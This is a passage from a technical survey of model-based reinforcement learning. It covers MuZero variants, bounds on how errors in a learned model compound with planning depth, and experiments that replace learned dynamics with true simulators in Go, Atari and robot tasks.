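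MuZero's Atari results are weaker evidence for planning with a learned model than its board-game results. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, matched MuZero's Atari score with a program that does no deep search and picks its actions directly from a policy network. Muesli learns a model, but only as an extra prediction task during training. This suggests that much of the benefit in Atari came from what the network learned by predicting rewards and values rather than from looking ahead. He and colleagues speculate similarly about MuZero itself.

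### Learning from a few simulations

MuZero's search works well with hundreds of simulations but can make the policy worse when it has only a few. Danihelka and colleagues give an example with three moves, whose values are 0, 0 and 1. The policy network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so picking a move at random from the policy earns 0.2 on average. If the program has two simulations and uses them to try the two most probable moves, it never looks at the third move and always earns 0. Training the network to imitate this choice makes the network worse.

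Their version, Gumbel MuZero, picks which moves to try by adding a random number to the logarithm of each move's probability and taking the moves with the highest totals. Because the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing moves from the policy without repeats. It then adds a term for each tried move's simulated value and plays the move with the highest new total. In the example, the best move is among the two tried about 49% of the time. If the value term is large enough to decide the choice, the average result rises from 0.2 to 0.49. Danihelka and colleagues prove that the method never does worse on average than the policy alone, provided the values are correct, which they may not be with a learned model.

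When more simulations are available, the program divides them into rounds. With 200 simulations, it might start with 16 moves, divide 50 simulations equally among them, drop the worse half, and repeat with the remaining moves until one is left. Danihelka and colleagues also changed the training target. MuZero trains its policy to match each move's share of the search visits, so a move with no visits gets a target of zero even though the search hasn't evaluated it. Gumbel MuZero assigns such a move the estimated average value of the position, which doesn't count for or against it.

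On a 9×9 Go board, the original MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move in training. In the Atari game *Ms. Pacman*, it failed with four or fewer. Gumbel MuZero learned both games with only two, and its Go results were reliable. With 400 simulations on a full-size Go board, it was at least as strong as the original. Each training game can therefore take much less computation, although the program still has to play real games to get its data.

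### Too many actions to list

MuZero's search stores a prior probability for every action at every node in the tree. This is manageable for the 362 moves in Go (361 points and a pass) but not for a robot. A simulated human body with 21 controls would have about 10 billion actions even if each control had only three settings, and real joints can take any angle within their range.

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions from the policy network at each point in the tree and searches only those. Actions with a high prior are more likely to be drawn, so using the full prior in the search formula as well would count the same preference twice. Sampled MuZero therefore divides each action's prior by the probability of drawing it. If it samples directly from the policy, these two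 probabilities cancel, and the search starts with roughly equal priors for the drawn actions.

In Go, a program that sampled 50 of the 362 moves played almost as well as one that considered them all. In *Ms. Pacman*, sampling three of the 18 actions nearly matched considering all of them, but two were too few to learn efficiently. Both results come from a single training run per setting. On tasks with a simulated humanoid that has 56 controls, such as running through corridors and over gaps, Sampled MuZero beat the published results with less than a tenth of the experience.

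Hubert and colleagues also tested the program on a benchmark that adds delays, missing information and randomness to simulated control tasks. It scored 289 on the easy level of the humanoid task, against 103 for the best of three model-free programs. At the medium level it scored 109, while none of the others reached 2. All four programs scored below 2 at the hard level. Sampling makes search possible with large action sets, but the dynamics function is still deterministic and must predict despite any disturbances the environment adds.

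### Latent states divided into objects

MuZero's single latent state has to represent everything that matters in a scene, and a small but important object can get lost among irrelevant ones. Two 2026 papers combine tree search with a model that represents objects separately. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* appeared in January. In June, *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov et al., 2026) presented a planner called COMET.

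COMET's encoder divides each image into "slots", ideally one for each object and one for the background. Vakhitov and colleagues train the encoder beforehand on images from random play and then leave it fixed. The dynamics model combines the action with each slot separately and predicts the next set of slots and the reward. When they tried to predict all the slots from a single representation of the action, the program performed poorly. The policy and value functions give each slot a learned relevance score, so that the objects that affect the task can count for more.

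Unlike MuZero, COMET trains its transitions against a target. Its loss includes the squared difference between each predicted slot and the slot the encoder finds in the real next image. The model therefore has to predict how every object changes, including objects that don't affect the reward. *Rollback* (2026) goes further by predicting future observations as video. The program returns to earlier points in the video model and tries different actions from there, aiming to improve a robot's policy with little physical practice.

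Vakhitov and colleagues compared COMET with UniZero, a MuZero-style planner with an undivided latent state, and with several programs that use objects but no tree search. Across eight tasks, COMET had the highest average score early in training. It did best on visually simple tasks in which the program had to pick out one object among distractors. It did about as well as the others in a shooting game where most of the objects mattered. In two robot tasks, pushing a cube and lifting a block, it did only moderately well, and a program without tree search did better. The researchers think this was probably because the encoder sometimes merged the cube with the background, which left the planner without a separate object to use.

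## How model errors grow with depth and how planners contain them

MuZero trains its dynamics function on sequences of five steps, but a search can apply the function many more times in a row, each time to its own previous output. Small errors then build up, which researchers call compounding error. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Then 9.6% of its ten-step predictions (1 − 0.99¹⁰) contain at least one mistake, as do 63% of its 100-step predictions.

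A planner can choose well with values that are only roughly right, so these percentages do not measure how much harm the errors do. The theory of planning with a wrong model therefore deals mainly with errors in value.

### The simulation lemma

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved that if a model is close enough to the real environment, a policy has nearly the same value in both. They called this the simulation lemma and used it to work out how often a learner must try each action in a state before relying on its model there. The accuracy required grows polynomially with the number of steps and the number of states, but Go has so many states that even this requirement is impractical. Kearns and Singh also did not cover methods, such as neural networks, that generalise from one state to another.

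Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the modern version with its constants. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's expected reward is off by at most ε_R in any state. Its transition probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε_T, summed over all possible next states. That sum counts every misplaced piece of probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus, so the model puts at most ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong states. Then for every policy and state,

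|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²),

where V is the true value and V̂ the value in the model. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which discounted rewards still count. It is 100 when γ is 0.99.

The proof takes a few lines. For a fixed policy, V = R + γPV and V̂ = R̂ + γP̂V̂, where PV is the average value of the next state. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

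V − V̂ = (R − R̂) + γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂).

The reward term is at most ε_R. Values range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so the next term, which comes from misplacing ε_T/2 of the probability, is at most γε_T / (2(1 − γ)). The last term is at most γD, where D is the largest value error in any state. So D ≤ ε_R + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma.

The transition term grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). A wrong transition can eliminate all the reward the policy would have earned afterwards, worth up to 1/(1 − γ), and the model can make such an error at each of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. A wrong reward affects only the step where it occurs, so reward errors grow linearly with the horizon.

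The table shows the effect for a model that predicts rewards perfectly but puts 1% of the probability on wrong next states at every step.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon, and highest possible value | Largest error under the lemma | Largest error under Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.997 (MuZero in Atari) | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

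In the last row the lemma allows an error three times the highest possible value, which is no information at all. Lobel and Parr explain that the proof charges for a fresh 1% mistake at every step, even on paths where the model has already gone wrong, until the total passes 100%. Their own bound counts only the probability still on the right path:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

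No general bound can be lower than this one, because a simple case reaches it. Suppose the real environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the model adds a 1% chance per step of falling into a state that gives no reward from then on. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's value is about 50.

Errors in a model's value estimates reduce reward only if they lead the planner to pick a worse policy. Lobel and Parr show that the policy the planner picks, which is the best one according to the model, falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the value error. The factor of two arises because the model's estimate may be too low for the truly best policy and too high for the one picked.

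### Why the bounds are pessimistic

Lecture notes by Jamieson, who teaches reinforcement learning at the University of Washington, give the error from wrong transitions exactly:

Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V,

where Q is the value of taking an action and then following the policy. The part (P − P̂)V is the amount by which the wrong transitions change the average value of the next state. The inverse in front of it adds up these amounts over all later steps, weighting each state by how often the policy reaches it in the model. An error therefore does no harm if the policy never gets to that state, or if the wrong next state is worth as much as the right one, as with the recoloured counters. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. The lemma assumes the worst each time: the largest error in every state, always in the same direction, and always swapping the best possible future for the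 worst.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version that drops one of these assumptions. It uses the model's average error on its training data, plus a term for how far the policy departs from the one that gathered the data. This is closer to what training reduces.

Error growth with the square of the horizon also assumes that rewards arrive throughout the horizon. In Go the only reward is the final result, so a value lies between −1 and +1 however long the game lasts, and wrong transitions can change it by at most 2. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, a ten-step line of play has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one wrong transition, so the average error from wrong transitions is at most 2 × 9.6%, or 0.19.

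How fast prediction errors grow depends on the environment too. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that the error after *n* steps is at most Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹), where Δ is the error of one step and K is the largest factor by which a step can multiply the distance between two states. If Δ is 0.01, this bound never exceeds 0.1 when K is 0.9, and it reaches 1 after 100 steps when K is 1. When K is 1.1, the bound is only 0.16 after ten steps but over 1,300 after 100. Chaotic systems behave more like this last case.

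Measured errors can grow much more slowly than the lemma permits. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the returns that several planners predicted for their plans with the returns they received. The predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 with a horizon of ten steps, and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30. Tripling the horizon raised the excess by about a sixth. The comparison is rough, since the ten-step figures pool more models, and much of the excess probably came from a value function that the researchers had deliberately fitted to give high estimates.

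### Search selects the errors in its favour

A model's average error can understate the error in the move a search chooses, because the search favors moves the model overestimates. Suppose ten moves have the same true value, and the model estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The program takes the move with the highest estimate, which is about 0.15 too high on average. With a hundred moves and the same error distribution, it is about 0.25 too high.

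Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on business decisions. The effect weakens as the options' true values move further apart. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected figures, the best-looking of three equal options is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations. This falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart.

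Overrating moves does no harm if they are all equally good, but it leads to worse choices when the model estimates some moves more accurately than others. Suppose one move is worth 0.5 and the model estimates it exactly, while all the others are worth 0.3 and have the same random error as before. With ten of these poorer moves, at least one looks better than the good move about 21% of the time. With a hundred, this rises to 90%, so considering more moves makes the choice worse.

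AlphaZero's search can also be misled, because its value function can overrate a position, but its simulator never leads the search to a position that could not arise. With a learned model, the values in the tree converge to those of the best policy in the model, as Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Where the model is inaccurate, that policy can be arbitrarily bad in reality, and more simulations only bring the search closer to it.

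Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Search or Scoring?*, a study of planners that control simulated robots from images. The planners use the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the ten whose predicted outcomes are closest to a picture of the goal, and samples the next 300 around those, for 30 rounds. If the candidates are about equally good, the winner should in theory look better than it is by about σ√(2 log N), where σ is the size of the model's errors and N is the number of candidates. This overrating grows slowly with N, so the 9,000 candidates sampled over 30 rounds would produce about 1.4 times as much as 100 candidates.

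For each failed task, Jia and colleagues had the model score an action sequence known to work. If that sequence scored higher than everything the planner had tried, they attributed the failure to the search, which had missed it. Otherwise, they attributed the failure to the model. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, 29 of one model's 34 failures came from the search. In Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored higher than the planner's attempts. In one case, the model predicted that the chosen actions would open a door, but the door stayed half open. Scores based on real outcomes in Metaworld separated success from failure well (0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but scores based on predicted outcomes were barely better than chance (0.54). A search four times larger brought the real outcome closer to the goal only in the tasks where the search had caused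 the failures.

Failures that look like model errors can come from the planner. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) kept three published models and their computing budgets fixed and changed only how the planner sampled actions. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts, so at least 55% of the original failures were avoidable without a better model.

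### Looking less far ahead

The simplest remedy is a shorter horizon. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a bound that shows the trade-off. Let γₑ be the discount factor that defines the real task, γ a smaller one used for planning, R the highest reward, and *n* the number of times the learner has tried each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner's loss is at most

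(γₑ − γ)R / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √( log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at that γ. The part before the plus sign is the cost of neglecting late rewards, which vanishes as γ approaches γₑ. The part after it is the cost of the model's errors, which grows with the planning horizon and shrinks with more data. The best γ usually lies in between, and a less accurate model calls for a shorter horizon.

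Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting. At a horizon of one step, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal. Longer horizons allow more policies to be optimal, so there is more chance that one is chosen because of a quirk in the data. They tested the prediction on 1,000 small random environments with γₑ set to 0.99. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data, but even with the largest data sets it averaged below 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps. Random environments with rewards everywhere probably favour short horizons, so this number should not be applied to chess.

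The same thing happened with an exact simulator. Jiang and colleagues ran a form of MCTS on RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated paths per decision. An intermediate search depth always did best, and the best depth grew with the number of paths. A tree built from too few samples is an inaccurate model even if every step in it is correct.

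Stopping the search early does the most harm when the payoff comes late, as with a chess sacrifice that wins the game twenty moves later. A value function at the leaves can make up for this, but with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a five-step search gives the leaf estimate 95% of its full weight, so the plan is hardly more reliable than the value function. KataGo, for example, has lost Go games because its value function misjudged a ring of its own stones that the opponent had surrounded.

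Short branched rollouts apply the same idea to training. MBPO, which Janner and colleagues published in 2019, starts from many states the program has visited, runs the learned model for a few steps from each, and trains the policy on the results. *pico-WAM* (2026) cites it as a standard answer to model error. If the model is right 99% of the time at each step, a five-step rollout goes wrong about 5% of the time, while a single 500-step rollout almost certainly goes wrong. Short rollouts give the program plenty of artificial experience, but only of situations close to those it has already met.

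Researchers still disagree about how deep a search a learned model can support. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) notes that long rollouts hurt performance in some studies, while MuZero kept improving with deeper search.

### Keeping to familiar moves

A planner can also avoid situations where its model is least accurate. MuZero's policy prior partly does this by directing simulations towards moves like those in its training games, as He and colleagues found. LOOP, a planner described in *Second Thoughts* (2026), uses a short lookahead with a value function at the end, and explicitly limits how far the search may stray from the policy. *Second Thoughts* adds a check after the search that compares the proposed plan with several runs of the ordinary policy in the same model. This can catch a plan that scored best by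 luck, but not an error that the model repeats every time.

Jia and colleagues tried a cruder version in Metaworld. They took the 30 recorded demonstrations whose start and end best matched the task, averaged their actions, and executed the averaged actions without using the model. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks. When they used the model to choose among demonstrations, they solved at most 87. In the block-pushing task, where the model was reliable, using the demonstrations as a starting point for the search worked better.

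The price, as with MuZero's prior, is that the search has less room to improve on what the program already does.

### Penalising uncertainty

A less restrictive method lets the planner search anywhere but penalizes predictions that rest on little data. A common way to find these is to train an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and differ elsewhere, and the planner can subtract a penalty in proportion to the difference. Five models take about five times as much computation as one, and they may still all make the same mistake.

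Oren and colleagues built uncertainty into MCTS. Each simulation carries back a value and an estimate of how uncertain its rewards and leaf value are, and the search score includes a multiple of that uncertainty. Suppose move A has an average value of 0.40 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and move B has 0.50 with 0.20. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B, so a cautious program plays A. Adding it gives 0.45 and 0.70, so a program that is exploring tries B. Oren and colleagues added it to encourage exploration, and their program solved tests with rare rewards that standard AlphaZero and MuZero practically could not.

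Kearns and Singh's 2002 algorithm was both pessimistic and optimistic about states it had not tested enough. It assumed that these states yielded no reward forever when it planned to earn reward, and that they alone yielded the maximum reward when it planned to explore.

Reliable uncertainty estimates are hard to get. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) reviews uncertainty-based methods, including uncertainty-aware MCTS, and concludes that they have worked in practice but lack sound theory and convergence guarantees. *Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go* (2026) argues that MuZero has no explicit measure of uncertainty that would let it reject confident values for latent states that match no legal position.

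### Replanning after each observation

MuZero starts a new search from the real position after every move, so errors in its latent states do not carry over. But the next search uses the same model and can misjudge the same move again. Lobel and Parr's limit of twice the value error already applies to a policy that sees the true state at every step.

Replanning helped much more in some of Yin and colleagues' tests than in others. Their planners carried out a whole plan, observed the result and planned again, for up to three rounds. In two navigation tasks, the original planner failed in 179 of 600 attempts after one round and in only 33 after three. In the block-pushing task, one of the models improved only from 23 failures in 150 attempts to 19. Each round also requires another full search, and replanning comes too late if the first plan has done something that cannot be undone.

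## Experiments that swap the learned model for the true one

Shorter horizons, uncertainty penalties and replanning are remedies for errors in the learned model, so they help only if those errors limit the planner. Researchers can check this by replacing a trained planner's learned dynamics with the exact simulator and leaving everything else unchanged. A large improvement means that model errors were limiting the planner. If performance changes little, the cause may be an inaccurate value function at the leaf nodes or a search that never tries the right actions. The planner may also have already been performing about as well as the task allows.

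### Longer searches in Go and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in Go, between MuZero, which searches with a learned model, and AlphaZero, which searches with the exact rules. During training, each MuZero search ran 800 simulations and took about 0.1 seconds. For the comparison, they gave both trained programs up to ten seconds per move. MuZero stayed about as strong as AlphaZero across the whole range of search times.

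MuZero's model of Go seems to stay useful several times deeper than the five-move sequences it was trained on, even though its errors should compound and do more harm as the search deepens. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) report an average search depth in 9×9 Go of about 15 moves with 400 simulations and about 30 with more than 10,000.

The comparison did not isolate the effect of the model, because each program had a separately trained network. A better value function in MuZero could have made up for a less accurate model.

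The results were different in Atari, where MuZero trained with 50 simulations per search. Its average score across the 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off, and fell slightly with much longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought this was "presumably due to greater model inaccuracy in Atari than Go", but they did not test this by searching with the real Atari emulator.

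Their results also fit another explanation. MuZero already did well in Atari with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy network's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy network had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. If so, even a perfect model would have added little.

Guei and colleagues found a similar split with much smaller networks. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, their programs grew stronger with every increase in simulations. In *Pong* the program already had the best possible score and kept it. In *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman* the scores fell once the searches reached thousands of simulations, possibly because model errors accumulated. But the Atari programs were weak by the standards of the field: the *Ms. Pacman* program averaged about 4,500 points, against 243,000 for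 DeepMind's MuZero. With a better-trained model, longer searches might not lower the scores.

### What search adds in training and in play

Knowing how much MuZero's search contributes helps separate these explanations. Hamrick and colleagues measured this on eight tasks. Five were games: the Atari games *Ms. Pacman* and *Hero*, Minipacman (a toy version of *Ms. Pacman* with randomly generated mazes), 9×9 Go, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. In the other three tasks, the program controlled a simulated body. It had to swing up and balance a double pendulum (Acrobot), make a cheetah run, and make a humanoid stand.

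MuZero searches during training, to compute its learning targets and pick its moves, and again during play. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off, and scaled the scores so that 0 was an untrained network and 100 the full program. Their weakest variant had a median score of 46.7. It used the model to look one step ahead when computing targets and took every move straight from the policy network. The next table shows what deeper search added when used only in training.

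| Task | Search for both | Search for moves only | Search for targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero* | 100.3 | 109.4 | 91.9 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 104.9 | 67.6 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 75.7 | 88.8 |
| *Ms. Pacman* | 92.5 | 57.7 | 46.0 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 34.5 | 48.8 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 | 27.7 | −0.1 |
| Median | 90.3 | 66.7 | 68.5 |

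In six of the eight tasks, a program that had used search throughout training scored at most 12 points lower when it played without search. The exceptions were Acrobot and Go. In Go, the program won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur standard, with search and 40% without it. For most of these tasks, then, the learned model helped mainly during training, and its errors during play could not have lowered the score much.

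In Acrobot, the program that used search only to compute its training targets learned nothing. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct the observations, the same program began to earn reward, which suggests that errors in the original model had prevented it from learning. In the other environments, the extra training usually sped up the early stages but made little difference to final scores.

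Training with searches limited to two steps still produced a reasonably strong policy network, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search improved the network further in those two tasks but made it worse in Minipacman. A learned model's errors have little opportunity to compound over two steps, which may be part of the reason such a model is often good enough.

These experiments all used a learned model in training, so they cannot show what exact rules would have added. Measuring that requires training two programs that differ only in their model. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) put AlphaZero and MuZero into one framework and compared them on 9×9 Go and 8×8 Othello. More simulations generally led to stronger play, but the better choice of program seemed to depend on the game, as DeepMind researchers had found with chess and Go. If exact rules gave a large advantage in training, AlphaZero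 would be the better choice in every board game.

### The true simulator in play

Hamrick and colleagues also swapped the learned model for the true simulator in every task except Go. Their trained programs searched with up to 625 simulations per move, first in the learned model and then in the simulator, using the same policy and value networks both times.

With the learned model and the usual number of simulations (between 10 and 50, depending on the task), search added 7.4 points to the policy network's own play. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points worse than usual. With the true simulator, larger searches improved on the usual score by a median of about 2 points. A perfect model therefore helped little at the usual number of simulations, and its main advantage was that larger searches no longer lowered the score.

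The medians hide large differences between tasks. With the true simulator, scores rose with the number of simulations in six of the seven tasks, but with the learned model they rose only in Acrobot and Sokoban. The score in *Ms. Pacman* changed most, more than doubling at 625 simulations in the true simulator. Part of this gain came from extra information. After Pacman eats a power pill, the ghosts are edible for a while, and the few frames that MuZero receives do not show when that will end. The simulator's internal state does, so a search inside it can time attacks in a way that a search using a model built from the screen could not.

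The *Ms. Pacman* results support Schrittwieser and colleagues' conjecture about Atari. Longer searches helped with the true simulator but not with the learned model, although the leaked information exaggerates the effect. The *Hero* results contradict the conjecture, because longer searches didn't help with the true simulator either, so an inaccurate model cannot be the reason. *Hero* fits the other explanation better, since the program that had searched throughout training played just as well after it stopped searching. The plateau in the average over 57 games probably reflects both kinds of game, but two games are too few to estimate the proportion.

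### Errors in the value function

The true simulator also let Hamrick and colleagues test the value function without errors from the learned model. They replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version did not use the policy prior and scored each action by the highest value found after it instead of the average.

Scores fell sharply with any amount of this search, even in the true simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one and take whichever leads to the state with the highest value. The true simulator predicts every state correctly, yet the program did much worse than if it had followed its policy network alone. Hamrick and colleagues think the value network had large errors for states that the policy rarely reaches. Some bad moves would then get high values, and a search that considers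 all moves equally would find them. The same selection effect makes a planner favour moves its model overrates, but here the errors come from the value function. MCTS is less affected because the policy prior steers it away from moves the policy gives low probability.

The value function also limited how much search helped in new mazes. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on others. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. With the true simulator, search helped more, especially for programs trained on few mazes, and scores did not begin to fall until 3,125 simulations. But they levelled off far below the score of a program trained on the test mazes, because the search still judged the positions it reached with a value function fitted to other mazes.

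### Searches that depend more on the model

He and colleagues instead removed the value network from MuZero's search. To evaluate a leaf, the search played random actions inside the model for a set number of steps and added up the predicted rewards. They ran it with the learned model and with the true one, and in each case they also tried a uniform policy prior, which gives every action the same probability. The tasks were Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and *Breakout*.

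| Task | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | worked to some extent, but far less well than the true model | beat the policy alone, by much less than the true model did |
| Lunar Lander | failed completely | beat the policy alone, by much less than the true model did |
| *Breakout* | failed completely | did not beat the policy alone |

Model error was clearly the main limit here. He and colleagues compared predicted rewards with real ones and found errors close to zero over a step or two. The errors grew over longer horizons, even within the five or ten steps that training had covered and even for the program's own policy. They were larger still for action sequences the program seldom chose.

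The researchers also used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same programs learned later. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the early models misjudged these later policies badly. If a model underrates a good policy, searching longer with that model will not correct the error. The program has to discover the better policy another way, such as by trying unusual moves in the real environment.

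Replacing the learned model with the true one made a large difference to He and colleagues' planner but a small one to most of Hamrick and colleagues' planners. Much of this contrast comes from how the experiments were designed. He and colleagues planned without a value network, so their Lunar Lander model had to predict up to 128 steps after training on sequences of ten, and their *Breakout* model up to 32 after training on five. MuZero normally uses its value network to estimate the return from the leaf onward, so this test exaggerates the harm from model errors. The tasks were also small and deterministic.

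Hamrick and colleagues' swap has the opposite bias. Their search kept the policy prior, which directed it towards actions for which the learned model was accurate. Because the search rarely tries unusual actions, a model can be badly wrong about them without much effect on the result. The small gain from exact dynamics therefore shows that MuZero works around its model's errors on familiar tasks, not that the model is accurate.

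### What the latent states contain

Guei and colleagues examined the model's errors directly by training MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns each latent state back into a board or screen image. They then compared the decoded images with the actual boards and screens from the game.

In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few predicted moves and blurred by the twentieth, but the predictions still roughly matched the real positions over whole games. In the three Atari games, the predictions roughly matched the real game for only about five steps, the length of the training sequences. Small moving objects disappeared first, including the ball in *Breakout* and the ghosts in *Ms. Pacman*. Some were missing even from latent states computed directly from the real screen, so the dynamics function was not the only source of error.

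The researchers also decoded a complete search tree from Gomoku, which contained moves onto occupied points and moves played after Black had won. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurred, but the predicted values still favoured Black, even after White had completed a row of five too late to count. In 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. MuZero's search cannot detect when a game is over, and this result explains why that does little harm.

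Value errors can also cancel out, because MCTS compares moves by averaging over many leaves. To imitate this averaging, Guei and colleagues averaged the predicted values of 15 or 30 successive states. In Go, the average was much more accurate than a single prediction, since the model overestimated some states and underestimated others. In Pong, averaging made no difference. The errors mostly went in one direction but were too small to affect play.

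Guei and colleagues offer a short argument for why a search can tolerate such a model. In standard theory, MCTS settles on the best move as the number of simulations grows. This remains true if the errors in the leaf values average out to zero. That condition is demanding, and KataGo's misjudgements of surrounded stones did not meet it.

Training with a decoder limits how far the study applies to MuZero in general, because it forces the latent states to keep information about the board that ordinary MuZero could discard. Guei and colleagues also never ran the same search with exact rules, so they show that a program can play well with an inaccurate model, but not how much the inaccuracy weakens its play.

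### When exact dynamics barely help

In some planners the search itself fails. In *IMWM* (June 2026), Gao, Han and colleagues studied programs that control simulated bodies from images. Like the planners in Jia and colleagues' study, their planner uses the cross-entropy method to look for actions whose predicted outcome matches a picture of the goal. It tests 9,000 sequences per search. In Two-Room, it must steer through a doorway to a point in the next room, and in OGBench-Cube, it must push a block to a target.

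Gao and colleagues replaced the learned predictions with the real environment and kept the scoring and the number of samples the same. In a separate test, they kept the learned model but changed the search to begin from the recorded demonstration that best matched the task. Each figure is the percentage of 600 attempts that succeeded.

| Planner | Two-Room | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 87.7 | 66.2 |
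| True dynamics | 85.5 | 76.8 |
| Learned model, search starting from a demonstration | 98.2 | 88.3 |
| Full IMWM | 99.2 | 94.7 |

True dynamics made no real difference in Two-Room, where the two-point drop is small next to the variation between batches of attempts. In OGBench-Cube they added 10.6 points, about half as much as the better starting point did. (The full IMWM also scores actions with a network that has learned from demonstrations which ones suit a given start and goal.)

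Even with the true dynamics, the planner failed mostly because its search did not produce a good plan to evaluate. In 86 of the 87 failed attempts in Two-Room and 127 of the 139 in OGBench-Cube, none of the candidate sequences reached the goal at either of the two points the researchers checked. When a candidate did reach the goal, the scoring nearly always ranked it first.

Gao and colleagues also prove a worst-case limit on this kind of search. Suppose a plan consists of *m* numbers between 0 and 1, and a plan works only if it lies within a distance ε of some target, which could be anywhere. Suppose also that all failing plans get the same score, so that the scores give no hint of where to look. A planner that tests *n* plans and then chooses one finds a working plan with probability at most

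(n + 1) · cₘ · εᵐ,

where cₘ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *m* dimensions. With ten numbers per plan, a distance of 0.2 and 9,000 tests, the limit is 0.24%. The model's accuracy does not appear in the formula. Real planners do much better than this because scores usually improve as a plan gets closer to the goal, which gives the search a direction to follow.

A demonstration helps by starting the search in a promising place, but it also supplies information that the original planner did not have. In a third task, moving a jointed arm to a target, starting from a demonstration instead cut the success rate from 83.2% to 64.8%. IMWM therefore includes a check that switches the demonstrations off when they look unreliable.

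The swap covered only two tasks, one scoring method and one search budget. Gao and colleagues tried a third task, pushing a T-shaped block, but had to exclude it because the simulator did not correctly restore the contacts between objects when the planner returned to an earlier state. Even a program that computes the true dynamics may therefore be unsuitable for search if it cannot return to an earlier state and try different actions from there. In other robot tasks the learned model causes the problem, as Jia and colleagues found in Metaworld.

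### New levels and new tasks

Most of these experiments tested programs in the environments they had trained in, where a policy network has had time to learn which actions work well. Search in a model might matter more in unfamiliar situations. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels are generated at random. They trained programs on 500 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. They did not try the true simulator, but they added the parts of MuZero one at a time.

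| Program | Average score on new levels (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Model-free learner | 0.36 |
| The same, also trained to predict rewards and values five steps ahead | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also trained to reconstruct images | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also trained to predict its own later latent states | 0.64 |

Training a model, without using it to choose actions or improve the policy, produced nearly two-thirds of MuZero's advantage over the model-free learner. Learning to predict evidently gave the network a better internal description of the game. Planning produced the rest of the advantage. Training the model on more than rewards and values then added a further gain as large as MuZero's entire advantage over the model-free learner.

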